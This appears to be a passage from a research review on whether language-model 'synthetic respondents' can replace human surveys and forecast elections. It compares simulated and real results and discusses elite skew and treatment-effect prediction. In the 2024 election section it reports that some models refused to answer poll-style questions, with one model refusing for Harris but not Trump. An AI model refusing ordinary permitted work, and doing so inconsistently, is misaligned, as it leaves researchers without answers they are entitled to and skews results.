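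The same model did far worse on a question about limiting cities' power to restrict dense housing, a proposal too recent to be in its training data. Among real respondents, 28 percent favored limiting local zoning rules, 43 percent wanted to keep them and 29 percent didn't know. The simulated figures were 59, 41 and 0 percent. The average error is (31 + 2 + 29) / 3, or about 21 points, and the simulation wrongly showed more support for limiting the rules than for keeping them.

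Giving the model more information about each respondent did not reliably make it more accurate. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) tested upgrading to GPT-5 and adding step-by-step reasoning, official records of whether each person had voted, and each person's real opinion of Trump's tariffs. One of the four configurations came within a point of the survey on voting intentions for Congress but was the least accurate on Trump's approval. The model given all this information missed the survey result by 11.3 points on whether to deport undocumented immigrants or give them legal status.

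Simulated respondents were even less accurate on subjects outside politics. *Synthetic Data vs Real Human Responses to Your Questions* (Morris and Leff, 2026) used questions submitted by polling and market researchers, which Verasight put to 2,000 adults and their simulated counterparts. The average error was 14.5 points across 52 questions on subjects including health care, education and technology. That average excludes questions that allowed several answers, which Verasight left out of the main analysis because the simulated results were so poor.

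THESEUS was Verasight's attempt to give the method its best chance. It cut the average error to 6.6 points on its 16 questions, but the errors varied widely:

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Trump's job approval | 2.1 |
| High-skill immigration | 4.1 |
| Tariffs | 5.3 |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high earners | 6.1 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
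| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Federal budget trade-offs | 11.0 |
| Having heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors on the top two questions are close to what chance alone would produce in a real poll of 1,000 people. Simulation is also least useful for these questions, since pollsters ask them constantly. Even on voting, synthetic polls can be less accurate than real ones. In 14 Senate races in November 2026, they had an RMSE of 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections*.

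Pollsters have asked about deportation for years and THESEUS still missed by 9.2 points, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Morris and colleagues emphasize partisanship instead. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote, so a model that has learned how partisans answer predicts both well. It has much less information for predicting answers that depend on recent news, on knowledge of an issue or on an opinion the person hasn't really formed.

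Raising the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real poll, ten times as many respondents would cut the chance error by about two-thirds. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference, which suggests that models from different companies share the same errors. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the model treated national figures in the news summary as instructions for every persona, so the personas' answers converged. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, lowering the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Morris and colleagues think that fine-tuning on survey data might help further, though new topics would still require new surveys.

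Other organizations with an interest in human surveys have reached similar conclusions. Prolific, a platform that recruits survey participants, tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans, using personas that ranged from no information to full interview transcripts. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, Prolific's researchers concluded that simulation suits exploratory work but can't replace measurement. The agreement between Verasight, Prolific and Pew counts for more because others outside the survey business have found the same thing.

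### Rare groups and the order of the prompt

Shor and colleagues tested 18 models of widely differing sizes on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of more than 17,000 people. They chose 2021 because it was the last year that all the models' training data was reasonably certain to cover. The models may therefore have seen the published results, which would make the test easier.

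Simple accuracy can flatter a model, because one that gives the majority answer for everybody will be right 90 percent of the time on an issue with 90 percent agreement. Shor and colleagues therefore also used the *proportionate reduction in error*:

PRE = (*E*₁ − *E*₂) / *E*₁,

where *E*₁ is the number of mistakes made by always guessing the majority answer and *E*₂ is the number the model makes. If 70 out of 100 people support a policy, guessing "support" every time produces 30 mistakes. A model that makes 24 mistakes has an accuracy of 76 percent but a PRE of only 0.2. A negative PRE means the model would have done better to ignore the personas.

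The models beat random guessing, but Shor and colleagues judged the errors too large for practical use. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently enough to suggest that scale will fix the errors. On every issue, the models relied heavily on the persona's party, with much less evidence that they used the other traits correctly.

This may explain why they did especially badly on less common groups such as Black Republicans. A model that mostly follows party stereotypes is of little use when a person's party and race suggest different answers. Simulation was supposed to help with these groups because ordinary polls contain too few of them.

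The order of the prompt also mattered. Giving the models the same facts about a respondent in the same words but a different order could change their estimates of public opinion by more than ten points. The elite skew in the earlier wealth tax example was only 4.5 points, so a study that used a single prompt could miss a skew of that size or find one that a different order would have reversed.

### Exaggerated groups and flattened groups

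Two of the main findings about group differences seem to conflict. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew report, Chapekis and colleagues found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In THESEUS, the parties differed less among simulated respondents than among real ones. Simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough and simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough, with average errors of 11.7 and 13.8 points, respectively.

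Exaggeration can come from how researchers collect the simulated answers. Taking only the most likely answer can turn a 15-point difference into a 100-point one, as in the example of rural and urban residents. It can also make every simulated respondent give the same answer. In Verasight's survey on researchers' questions, 43 percent of real respondents called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in today's job market, compared with 100 percent of simulated respondents.

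Santurkar and colleagues found that a tuned model can be almost certain of one option, so letting it answer freely many times would not necessarily help. Asking it to state probabilities, as THESEUS does, avoids this problem.

Stated probabilities pull group totals toward 50/50 only when the model is too cautious, for example when it gives 70 percent for someone who is 95 percent likely to approve of Trump. If the probabilities are right, the group totals will be right too. Such caution should flatten every lopsided group, but in THESEUS, Black voters, young people and college graduates, who all lean Democratic, did not come out too evenly divided. Morris and colleagues describe this as a paradox.

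The way THESEUS builds its personas offers a better explanation. Each persona's race, age and education come from a real person's census record, but separate statistical models predict its party, ideology and vote, so a persona can have a combination that is rare among real people. For example, if a demographic group is half Republican and half Democratic, and nearly everyone in it votes for their own party, drawing party and vote independently will give about half of the simulated Republicans a Democratic vote. A language model that gives weight to both facts will place those personas near the political center, so simulated Republicans will look too moderate even if the model can predict real Republicans' views perfectly.

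This would explain why the flattening affected parties but not races or age groups, but Verasight did not test it. Verasight also tried copying political traits from similar real respondents, which would keep each person's party and vote together, and found that this generally made the overall results less accurate. Comparing the party errors under the two methods would show whether mismatched traits caused the flattening.

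It is easy to mistake flattening for elite skew. Suppose 70 percent of people without degrees and 50 percent of graduates favor a policy. A model that pulls every group toward 50 percent will move the less educated group toward the graduates' position and leave the graduates where they are. The errors will be larger for people with less education and will run toward elite opinion, as they would under inheritance, even if elite writing had no influence on the model. Researchers can tell the two apart by including policies that graduates support by large majorities and other people are split on. For those policies, flattening would lower the estimate of support among graduates, while inheritance would raise the estimate for everyone else.

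### Are the errors larger for people with less education or income?

Many of the published group comparisons concern party, race or age. Pew's summary highlights Republicans and Black adults, and Morris's first report gives Trump's approval by race and age. In that report, the model estimated disapproval of Trump among Black respondents at 85 percent, when the actual figure was 70 percent. These results show that simulations can be least accurate for groups that stereotypes describe poorly, but they don't isolate the effects of education or income.

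Qu and Wang (2024), as summarized by Shor and colleagues, found that models predict the opinions of educated, upper-class, liberal white American men more accurately than those of other groups. This fits the idea that models have the most information about the people who write most. It could also mean these men are easier to predict, since educated people's opinions tend to follow party lines more closely.

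On political questions, the difference by education looks small. The average error in THESEUS ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 points across education groups and varied much more across questions. Its personas included party, ideology and past vote, and education may explain little beyond these.

The difference is much larger on questions about everyday life. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics* gives real and simulated answers by education and income for the survey that Morris and Leff analyzed. Each pair of figures in the table below shows the real percentage first and the simulated one second. For three of the questions, the table combines neighboring answer options.

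| Share of respondents who | All adults | High school or less | Four-year degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| call an undergraduate degree at least somewhat important in the job market | 63 → 100 | 51 → 100 | 76 → 100 |
| always or usually found it easy to get health care | 78 → 40 | 75 → 17 | 81 → 67 |
| unplug from all devices at least a few times a week | 46 → 14 | 46 → 5 | 46 → 27 |

On all three questions, the error for the least educated group is at least twice the error for graduates. The pattern is stronger for income. The errors are 41, 73 and 46 points for people earning under $50,000, and 24, 12 and 3 points for those earning over $150,000.

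Combining answer options makes the contrast sharper. If every option counts separately, about 64 percent of the simulated answers for the least educated group would have to change to match the real ones, compared with 49 percent for graduates. Three questions are also too few to establish a general rule.

The direction of the errors is a poor match for simple inheritance of graduates' opinions. The simulation erred toward graduates' opinion only on the question about degrees, and there it went well past the 76 percent of graduates who consider a degree important. On health care, graduates report slightly easier access than the public as a whole, so a model that had absorbed their answers would have made access look too easy, but the simulation made it look much too hard. On unplugging, graduates and the least educated group gave the same answer, so there was no gap for a model to inherit,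 yet the simulation was still off by 32 points.

The last two errors look more like a stereotype of how poorer people live. In the simulation, nobody earning under $50,000 said they usually found it easy to get health care, while 73 percent of real respondents in that group did. The simulation also had 39 percent of the richest group and 3 percent of the poorest unplugging at least a few times a week. The real figures were 42 percent for the richest and 49 percent for the poorest.

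Taking the most likely answer can't fully explain this. When asked about health care, people earning under $50,000 most often answered "always," but the model never gave that answer. An educated observer who reads about inequality but knows few poor people might make the same mistake. If so, the model would have inherited elites' beliefs about the public rather than elites' own opinions. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask graduates to guess how poorer people answered these questions.

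Verasight's political questions would make a better test because they cover immigration and taxes on the rich. If models inherit elite blind spots, their errors on these two topics should lean in opposite political directions. But Verasight reports the errors as absolute values, which don't show their direction.

The zoning question is an exception. Even among people with an opinion, only 39 percent of real respondents wanted to limit local zoning rules, compared with 59 percent of simulated ones. Loosening these rules is popular among economists and policy writers, so the simulated answers may well lean toward elite opinion. But Morris did not break the answers down by education, so we can't tell from his report whether graduates favor the idea more than other people do.

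Researchers can also write their own beliefs about less educated people into the prompt. The THESEUS prompt stated that people with lower education are much more likely to answer "don't know" on policy questions, and that 18 to 35 percent of answers on obscure topics should be "don't know." This guidance may be accurate, and it addresses a weakness of earlier simulations, which almost never produced that answer. But if simulated people without degrees then express fewer opinions than simulated graduates, the pattern may come from the prompt rather than from the model's training.

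## Simulated voters compared with election results

Election results are a better standard than surveys for judging simulated respondents, because elections have an official count and surveys have errors of their own. Elections also allow an *out-of-sample test*, in which researchers record a model's prediction before the vote, so the result can't have leaked into its training data. In the United States, college graduates have recently voted more Democratic than other voters, so an elite skew toward graduates' preferences should make a model overestimate the Democratic vote.

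Elections are rare, which limits this comparison. Fourteen Senate races on one day provide little more evidence than one race about whether a model leans toward a party, because a national swing moves all of them together.

### The 2024 presidential election

In most tests from 2024, models were too favorable to Democrats, though not consistently. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) analyzed predictions that nine model configurations made almost daily during the campaign. Given an exit-poll-style question, such as "Is your opinion of Kamala Harris favorable, or unfavorable?", the models predicted what percentage of voters would give each answer, rather than answering as individual voters.

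All nine models overestimated Harris's popularity. The median prediction was about 60 percent favorable, 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80 percent. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller. The models underestimated his ratings by 5 to 8 points compared with the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls, but overestimated them compared with the other three. Web search did not reliably make the predictions more accurate.

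If the models had treated liberals as the whole electorate, they should have underestimated Trump's popularity as well as overestimating Harris's. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had less information about Harris, who became a candidate only months before the election, and that unrepresentative training text and safety tuning may have contributed, but they tested none of these explanations. Limited information could explain a large error, but not why all nine models erred in her favor, especially since her ratings were worse as vice president than as a candidate. The polls are also an imperfect benchmark because they covered populations ranging from all adults to likely voters, while the models were predicting the answers of people who had voted. Some models also refused to answer, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump.

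The predictions came from a larger dataset. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models from July to November 2024. Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers inferred a prediction from other answers. They asked how all voters, and how each candidate's voters, would answer the same exit-poll question. In a simplified version with two candidates, let *a* be the share of all voters who give some answer, *h* the share of Harris voters and *t* the share of Trump voters. If *w* is Harris's share of the vote, then

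*a* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*t*, so *w* = (*a* − *t*) / (*h* − *t*).

Suppose a model predicts that 50 percent of all voters, 80 percent of Harris voters and 30 percent of Trump voters would give a certain answer. Then *w* is 20/50, or 40 percent, which implies a Trump win. When Cen and colleagues applied this calculation to different exit-poll questions, the same model's predictions sometimes implied a Harris win and sometimes a Trump win. A lean on one question, such as favorability, may therefore not carry over to a model's other predictions about the electorate.

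Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) used a more direct method, asking a model for each candidate's vote share in each state. Their paper, *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, is dated the day before the election. The model also favored Harris, giving her 303 electoral votes and a 95 percent chance of winning. Its forecasts leaned toward Democrats in swing states but not in safe ones. When the researchers asked about 2020, a result in its training data, its average error was less than half a point, so a test on past elections would have made the model look very accurate.

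The 95 percent figure is also too high for a reason unrelated to politics. Bradshaw and colleagues multiplied the states' probabilities together as if forecast errors in different states were independent, but a forecaster who overestimates a candidate in Pennsylvania has usually overestimated her in Michigan too.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, tested three prompts for simulating individual voters. The first gave the model each persona's demographic traits, such as age, ethnicity, education, income and place of residence, and asked for a vote. The second added the parties' platforms and the candidates' biographies. In the third, the model first placed the persona on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, then voted as that persona with the ideology added to the description.

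For each state, Yu and colleagues compared Trump's simulated share of the two-party vote with his real share. They averaged the signed errors, giving more weight to states with more electoral votes. In the table below, positive numbers mean the simulation overestimated the Democratic share. The 2020 column covers 21 states, and the 2024 columns cover 11 competitive states.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, 2020 | GPT-4o, 2024 | Llama 3.1, 2024 |
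|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | +22.8 | +21.4 | +20.0 |
| With platforms and biographies | +15.0 | +26.0 | +10.2 |
| With ideology, in two steps | −0.3 | +3.0 | +5.4 |

These errors are in vote share, and the error in the margin between the candidates is twice as large. The two-step method's 3-point error for GPT-4o in 2024 therefore shifted the margin about 6 points toward Harris. The method also showed Trump losing Pennsylvania, Michigan, Georgia and Nevada, all of which he won, and gave him only 35 percent in Nevada. Two other models tested with this method had larger errors, including DeepSeek-V3, which was nearly 15 points too Democratic.

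The table is strong evidence that GPT-4o and Llama overestimated Democrats when given little information. But simulations could also overestimate Republicans. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of real participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies, the first two prompts produced Republican shares of 63 and 66 percent, compared with the participants' actual share of 48 percent. The simulations also exaggerated demographic differences. For 2020, simulated men preferred Trump by nearly 48 points, compared with 2 points among real men.

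With the two-step method (the last row of the table), GPT-4o was nearly unbiased for 2020 and 3 points too Democratic for 2024. The national two-party vote moved about 3 points toward Trump between those elections, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, according to Bradshaw and colleagues, so the method may have largely reproduced the 2020 result. A model that repeats the previous election's result will look liberal whenever the country moves to the right. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't account for the first row, where GPT-4o was just as far off for 2020, even though that result was in its training data.

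### The 2024 European Parliament elections

Neruda and colleagues point out that nearly all simulated elections concern the American two-party system. *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2024) is a large exception. It used three language models to predict the votes of about 26,000 people across the European Union. The personas came from a 2023 EU survey and included demographic traits, political interest, left-right position and attitudes toward the EU. The study collected its predictions in June 2024, around the time of the vote.

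The predictions largely failed. GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83 percent, compared with an actual average of 49 percent. It correctly predicted the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries, and its average errors in party vote shares ranged from 7 to 15 points. Results were worse when von der Heyde and colleagues provided only demographics, without attitudes. Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns, and the small model Mistral 7B could not complete the task.

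The turnout error is interesting because it doesn't favor the left or the right. Educated people vote more than others, so a model that assumed everyone was as engaged as people who write about politics would overestimate turnout. But the error could also have more ordinary causes. The model gave one answer per persona, which can turn probable voters into certain ones, and people who agree to take a survey are probably more likely to vote than those who refuse.

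The errors in vote share were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024) reports that GPT underestimated support for the far right in Germany. German graduates vote for the far right less often than other Germans do, so either an elite skew or a left skew would produce this error. Sparse training data on some countries may be a third cause, since predictions were worse for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages than for Western countries with widely used languages. Prompting in a country's own language did not generally help.

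### The 2026 midterms: Senate races

The 2026 midterms allow a better comparison because two teams simulated American voters and published their estimates alongside polling averages. Democrats won control of the Senate and at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

Verasight's Senate forecasts were an out-of-sample test. For each of 14 competitive races, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a table that divides the population into 21 million combinations of traits and location. It adjusted this table to match the 2024 election result and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the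 same day.

The simulation had a larger RMSE than the polls on the margin between the parties (8.3 points against 6.4). Both were too Republican on average, the simulation by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. The simulation correctly predicted the winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls did so in 10.

The reported figures show how much of the simulation's error was a uniform lean. For any set of errors,

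RMSE² = (average signed error)² + (spread around that average)².

The spread is √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 points for the polls. Even with the average lean removed from both, the simulation would still have been somewhat less accurate about how the states differed from one another. About two-thirds of its extra squared error came from its larger lean and one-third from its larger spread.

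The lean itself has two parts:

simulation − result = (simulation − polls) + (polls − result).

The simulation was 5.7 points too Republican and the polls were 3.8 points too Republican, so only 1.9 points of the lean are the simulation's own. Verasight scored both against preliminary returns from two days after the election, but later changes to the count don't affect the 1.9-point difference, because the result cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

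The 3.8 points of error that the polls and the simulation share may not have the same cause. Some polls are wrong because the people who answer don't represent the voters, and simulated people can't refuse an interview. But any forecast made five weeks early will miss a late swing, and Verasight's personas relied on survey figures for party identification. The model may also have read polls in training. The comparison does show that it would be unfair to blame the language model alone for the 5.7-point lean.

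### The 2026 midterms: the House vote

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from the University of Amsterdam, made an error in the other direction. They drew on research into how people answer survey questions by recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and then choosing a response. They gave their personas written biographies and memories of important events, and gave some of them news to read, before asking about turnout and candidate choice. They then used a statistical model to turn one week of simulated answers into national and district estimates.

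The estimated Democratic lead in the House vote was 18.7 points, when the polling average showed 8.7. Jonaitis and colleagues describe the problem as a leftward bias, which was a reasonable description before the election. Montanaro and Conley (2026), in *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*, put the House vote at 56 to 42 percent, a lead of 14 points. Earlier counts were similar, with a lead of 13.5 points on November 10 (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026) and an implied lead of 13.7 points on November 12 (King, *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*, 2026).

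Measured against the 14-point lead, the simulation was 4.7 points too Democratic and the polls were 5.3 points too Republican. The polls were closer than the simulation to the November 10 count, so the two were about equally accurate. The simulation was 10 points more Democratic than the polls, which made it look biased to the left, but roughly half of that gap was polling error. Averaging the simulation and the polls would have given a lead of 13.7 points, which is almost exactly right, but nobody had a reason to expect the errors to cancel.

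| Test | Simulation − result | Polls − result | Simulation − polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Senate races (Verasight) | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| National House vote (Jonaitis and colleagues) | +4.7 | −5.3 | +10.0 |

Professional forecasters, prediction-market traders and anyone else who relied on these polls started from numbers that understated Democratic support. If models have an elite skew of their own, their simulations should be more Democratic than the polls. The last column shows that one simulation is more Democratic than the polls and the other is less.

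### Why the two simulations erred in opposite directions

The Amsterdam team tested part of the explanation by comparing its full method, which adds biographies, memories and news, with a version that used only demographics. The full method produced a larger Democratic lead. The team describes this as a move in the direction the polls suggested, which implies that the demographics-only version was less Democratic than the polls. The full method overshot the polls by 10 points.

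Jonaitis and colleagues also randomly assigned personas either to judge from news or to answer from memory without news. The news group gave Democrats a larger lead, though with substantial uncertainty. Because of the random assignment, this is the best evidence about any single component. The team did not isolate the effects of all the others, so the contributions of the biographies and the memories are unknown.

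The news was bad for Republicans in 2026, when the cost of living and a war with Iran were major issues. A persona given a news story just before answering may weight it more heavily than a real voter, who also has old loyalties and may not have read the story. In Verasight's earlier work, adding news to the prompt made most answers worse. Yu and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because adding campaign information made GPT-4o more Democratic in 2024 and Llama less so.

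Verasight's use of the 2024 vote could have pushed its estimates toward Republicans, but this is an inference from the design. Many pollsters have a related problem because they ask people how they voted in the last election and weight the sample to match the actual result. This works only if people answer accurately. In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe and Foley of the election research group State Navigate conclude that a disproportionate number of Trump's 2024 voters no longer say they voted for him.

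Suppose 100 voters split evenly in 2024, but two of the Trump voters have since turned against him and now tell pollsters they voted for Harris. If those two vote Democratic and everyone else votes for the same party again, the Democrats win 52 to 48. In a perfectly representative poll, 52 people will say they voted for Harris and 48 will say Trump. The pollster, knowing that the real split was even, will weight each group to 50 and report a tie instead of a 4-point Democratic lead.

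Nuttycombe and Foley estimate that the real effect understated Democrats by 1 to 2 points in a typical poll, which would explain well under half of the polls' miss. Simulated personas don't misremember their votes, so the same error would have to enter less directly, such as through the model's training data. If disillusioned Trump voters have stopped saying they voted for him, the people described as Trump voters in surveys and articles are mostly the loyal ones. A model that learned from those descriptions would overestimate how likely a persona who voted for Trump is to vote Republican again.

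But the personas did more than repeat their 2024 votes. The national margin moved about 15 points toward Democrats between the 2024 presidential vote and the 2026 House vote. The simulation was 5.7 points too Republican, so if the 14 Senate states moved by a similar amount, it captured most of the change.

Verasight compared its model's simulated answers with group estimates from the CNN Voter Poll and found the largest errors among young people, people who did not vote in 2024 and independents who lean toward neither party. The correlation between simulated and real group differences was 0.79, but the simulated differences were too small.

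Errors in one group of voters can easily be large enough to distort a statewide forecast. In a hypothetical state where independents make up a quarter of voters and favor the Democrat by 60 to 40, a model that splits them evenly would get the statewide margin wrong by 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. A model that defaults to 50/50 for voters with no party affiliation can therefore miss a landslide, because voters without firm loyalties tend to favor the same candidate in landslides.

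The two tests differed in too many other ways to settle the matter. One covered Senate candidates in 14 states and the other covered the House nationally, and the teams described people and estimated the vote differently. Running both designs with the same model in the same week, and including or omitting the news, the biographies and the 2024 vote separately, would show which of them changes the estimate. One informal test suggests that current information matters a great deal. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), all ten chatbots predicted a Democratic Senate when they could consult polls, but six predicted a Republican one when they couldn't.

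### Liberal bias or ignorance of disengaged voters

Simulations of the 2024 election mostly overestimated Democrats, as would be expected if models had learned a liberal bias from educated liberals. This was especially true of the ratings of Harris and the simulations that used only demographics. In Verasight's Senate test, however, GPT-6 Sol's state estimates were more Republican than both the polls and the election results. The Amsterdam estimate was too Democratic, but it differed from the election result by less than half as much as it differed from the polls. If the direction of the error depends on what researchers write into the personas, the error can't simply be a fixed trait of language models. Audits of models' political opinions would not have revealed that the direction varies, since recent models still give left-leaning answers.

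The idea that models inherit elite blind spots fits the result slightly better if they inherit elites' expectations rather than their preferences. In 2026, people who followed the polls expected a smaller Democratic win than occurred. A model that had absorbed their view would have underestimated the Democratic margin about as much as the polls did. This doesn't explain Verasight's extra 1.9 points, although a gap that small in a single election could be chance.

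A model that poorly represents people who pay little attention to politics could err in favor of either party. Nuttycombe and Foley describe the people who no longer admit they voted for Trump as younger, less regular, non-white and politically disaffected voters, from groups in which he made large gains in 2024. They overlap with the voters whom Verasight's model simulated worst. Such people write little about politics, so a model may have little information about them and miss shifts in their votes. It would then overestimate support for Democrats in 2024, when many of these voters moved toward Trump, and for Republicans in 2026, when many moved away.

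This would be an elite blind spot, since politically engaged people often misjudge the same voters, but it would not always favor the same party. It fits the two-step results for 2024 and the Senate results for 2026. It does not explain why the demographics-only prompts were about 20 points too Democratic or why nine model configurations overestimated Harris's popularity, so some models from 2024 probably also leaned Democratic. A fair test would apply the same simulation method to both elections, using models whose training ended before each vote, and report signed errors separately for regular and irregular voters.

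## Predicting public reactions to messages and policies

A campaign choosing between two advertisements needs to know how much each would change voters' minds, rather than how many voters already agree with it. Researchers measure this with a randomized experiment. They show a message to a randomly chosen group of people but not to a second group, then ask both groups the same question. The difference between the two groups' answers is the *treatment effect*.

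Suppose 54 percent of people who see no message support a wealth tax, compared with 57 percent of those who read an argument for it. The treatment effect is 3 percentage points. To predict it, a researcher asks a language model to answer for each group and subtracts the first result from the second. If the simulated figures are 44 and 47 percent, both are 10 points too low, but the predicted effect is right because the subtraction cancels the error. If they are 54 and 60 percent, the first figure is correct, but the predicted effect is twice the true one.

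A model can therefore misjudge what the public thinks and still correctly predict how people will react, or the reverse. If its predicted reactions were skewed toward elites, it would overrate the arguments that persuade educated people and underrate those that persuade everyone else.

### The archive of 70 experiments

Most research on this question starts from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). The study covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each condition.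 The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions.

The same project later appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), with slightly different totals and a more modest comparison. The paper describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses so that individual mistakes partly cancel. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results can't explain that accuracy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

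GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects measured in 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once, though about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. One likely reason is that the interventions in a megastudy usually share a goal, such as getting people vaccinated, so their effects are harder to tell apart than those of experiments on unrelated subjects. If so, the megastudies more closely resemble a campaign's choice among messages with the same goal.

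GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, the economist Steve Bickley (2026) puts the predicted effects at around twice the real ones. The cause is unknown. The exaggeration could come from the model's training on published studies, since researchers publish large effects more readily than small ones. It could also arise because a simulated person always reads the message, while real participants skim. Assuming that people will read the whole message is a common mistake among those who write messages for a living.

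Bickley reports that the model did broadly well across demographic groups, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. A model that had learned only how educated liberals react would not be expected to do better for Republicans. The Republican result also contrasts with Pew's simulated surveys, which had especially large errors for Republicans, though a model could get their starting opinions wrong and still predict how a message would change them. But party is a poor stand-in for education, and a direct test of elite skew would compare people with and without degrees.

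### What a high correlation leaves out

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It compares each number with its own set's average, so adding 5 points to every prediction doesn't change the correlation, because the average rises by 5 points too. Suppose four messages really change support by −2, 0, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 3, 5, 7 and 9. The correlation is 1, but the average signed error is +5 points, and a campaign that trusted the model would expect the first message to gain 3 points when it actually loses 2. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the correlation either, so GPT-4's predictions could correlate so strongly with the real effects while exaggerating them.

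An elite skew would probably not be constant, since it would favor some messages over others. That kind of error does lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much. In this invented example, the model gets every personal story right and overrates every expert endorsement by 2 points:

| Type of message | Real effects (points) | Predicted effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Four expert endorsements | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
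| Four personal stories | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

The stories work better than the endorsements by 2 points on average, but the model predicts no difference. Yet the correlation across all eight messages is 0.91, higher than the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4 can predict a lot about what persuades Americans, but it does not rule out a skew of this kind. To find one, researchers would have to average the signed errors separately for each type of message, after allowing for the general exaggeration.

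### Newer tests

Most later studies find that models can usually predict the direction of an effect. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three foreign policy experiments with GPT-4o. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice in an epidemic is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. Another tested whether people read hostile intent into a damaging military incident, and the third tested whether they reject a proposal because an adversary made it. The simulations matched the human results on direction and statistical significance in all three experiments when people decided alone, and on direction in five of six comparisons when they deliberated in groups. The simulated effect sizes were less reliable. These biases are also standard material in psychology textbooks, so GPT-4o's training data will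 have described them many times.

*LLMs in the Lab*, a smaller test on a math reasoning task and a social judgment task, had a similar result. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all predicted the direction of the effects correctly, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size.

Field experiments are harder to simulate because they measure what people do in ordinary life. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78 percent accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics research, though the models may have seen some of these experiments in training. Accuracy was lower on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Educated people might well misread others on these subjects, but anyone would find them hard to predict.

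*The AI interviewer* summarizes a result that matters more for elite skew. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when an argument persuades graduates but not other people. Most of those interactions probably did not involve education. Still, a model that often misses interactions is unreliable for predicting whether two groups will react differently.

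The least favorable evidence comes from climate research. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 climate interventions. It compared the models with two regressions, which are simple statistical formulas fitted to real answers. On 100-point scales, the language models' predictions of individual people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, barely worse than the regressions' 23 to 24. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. An error of 9 points is three times the effect of the wealth tax message in the earlier example.

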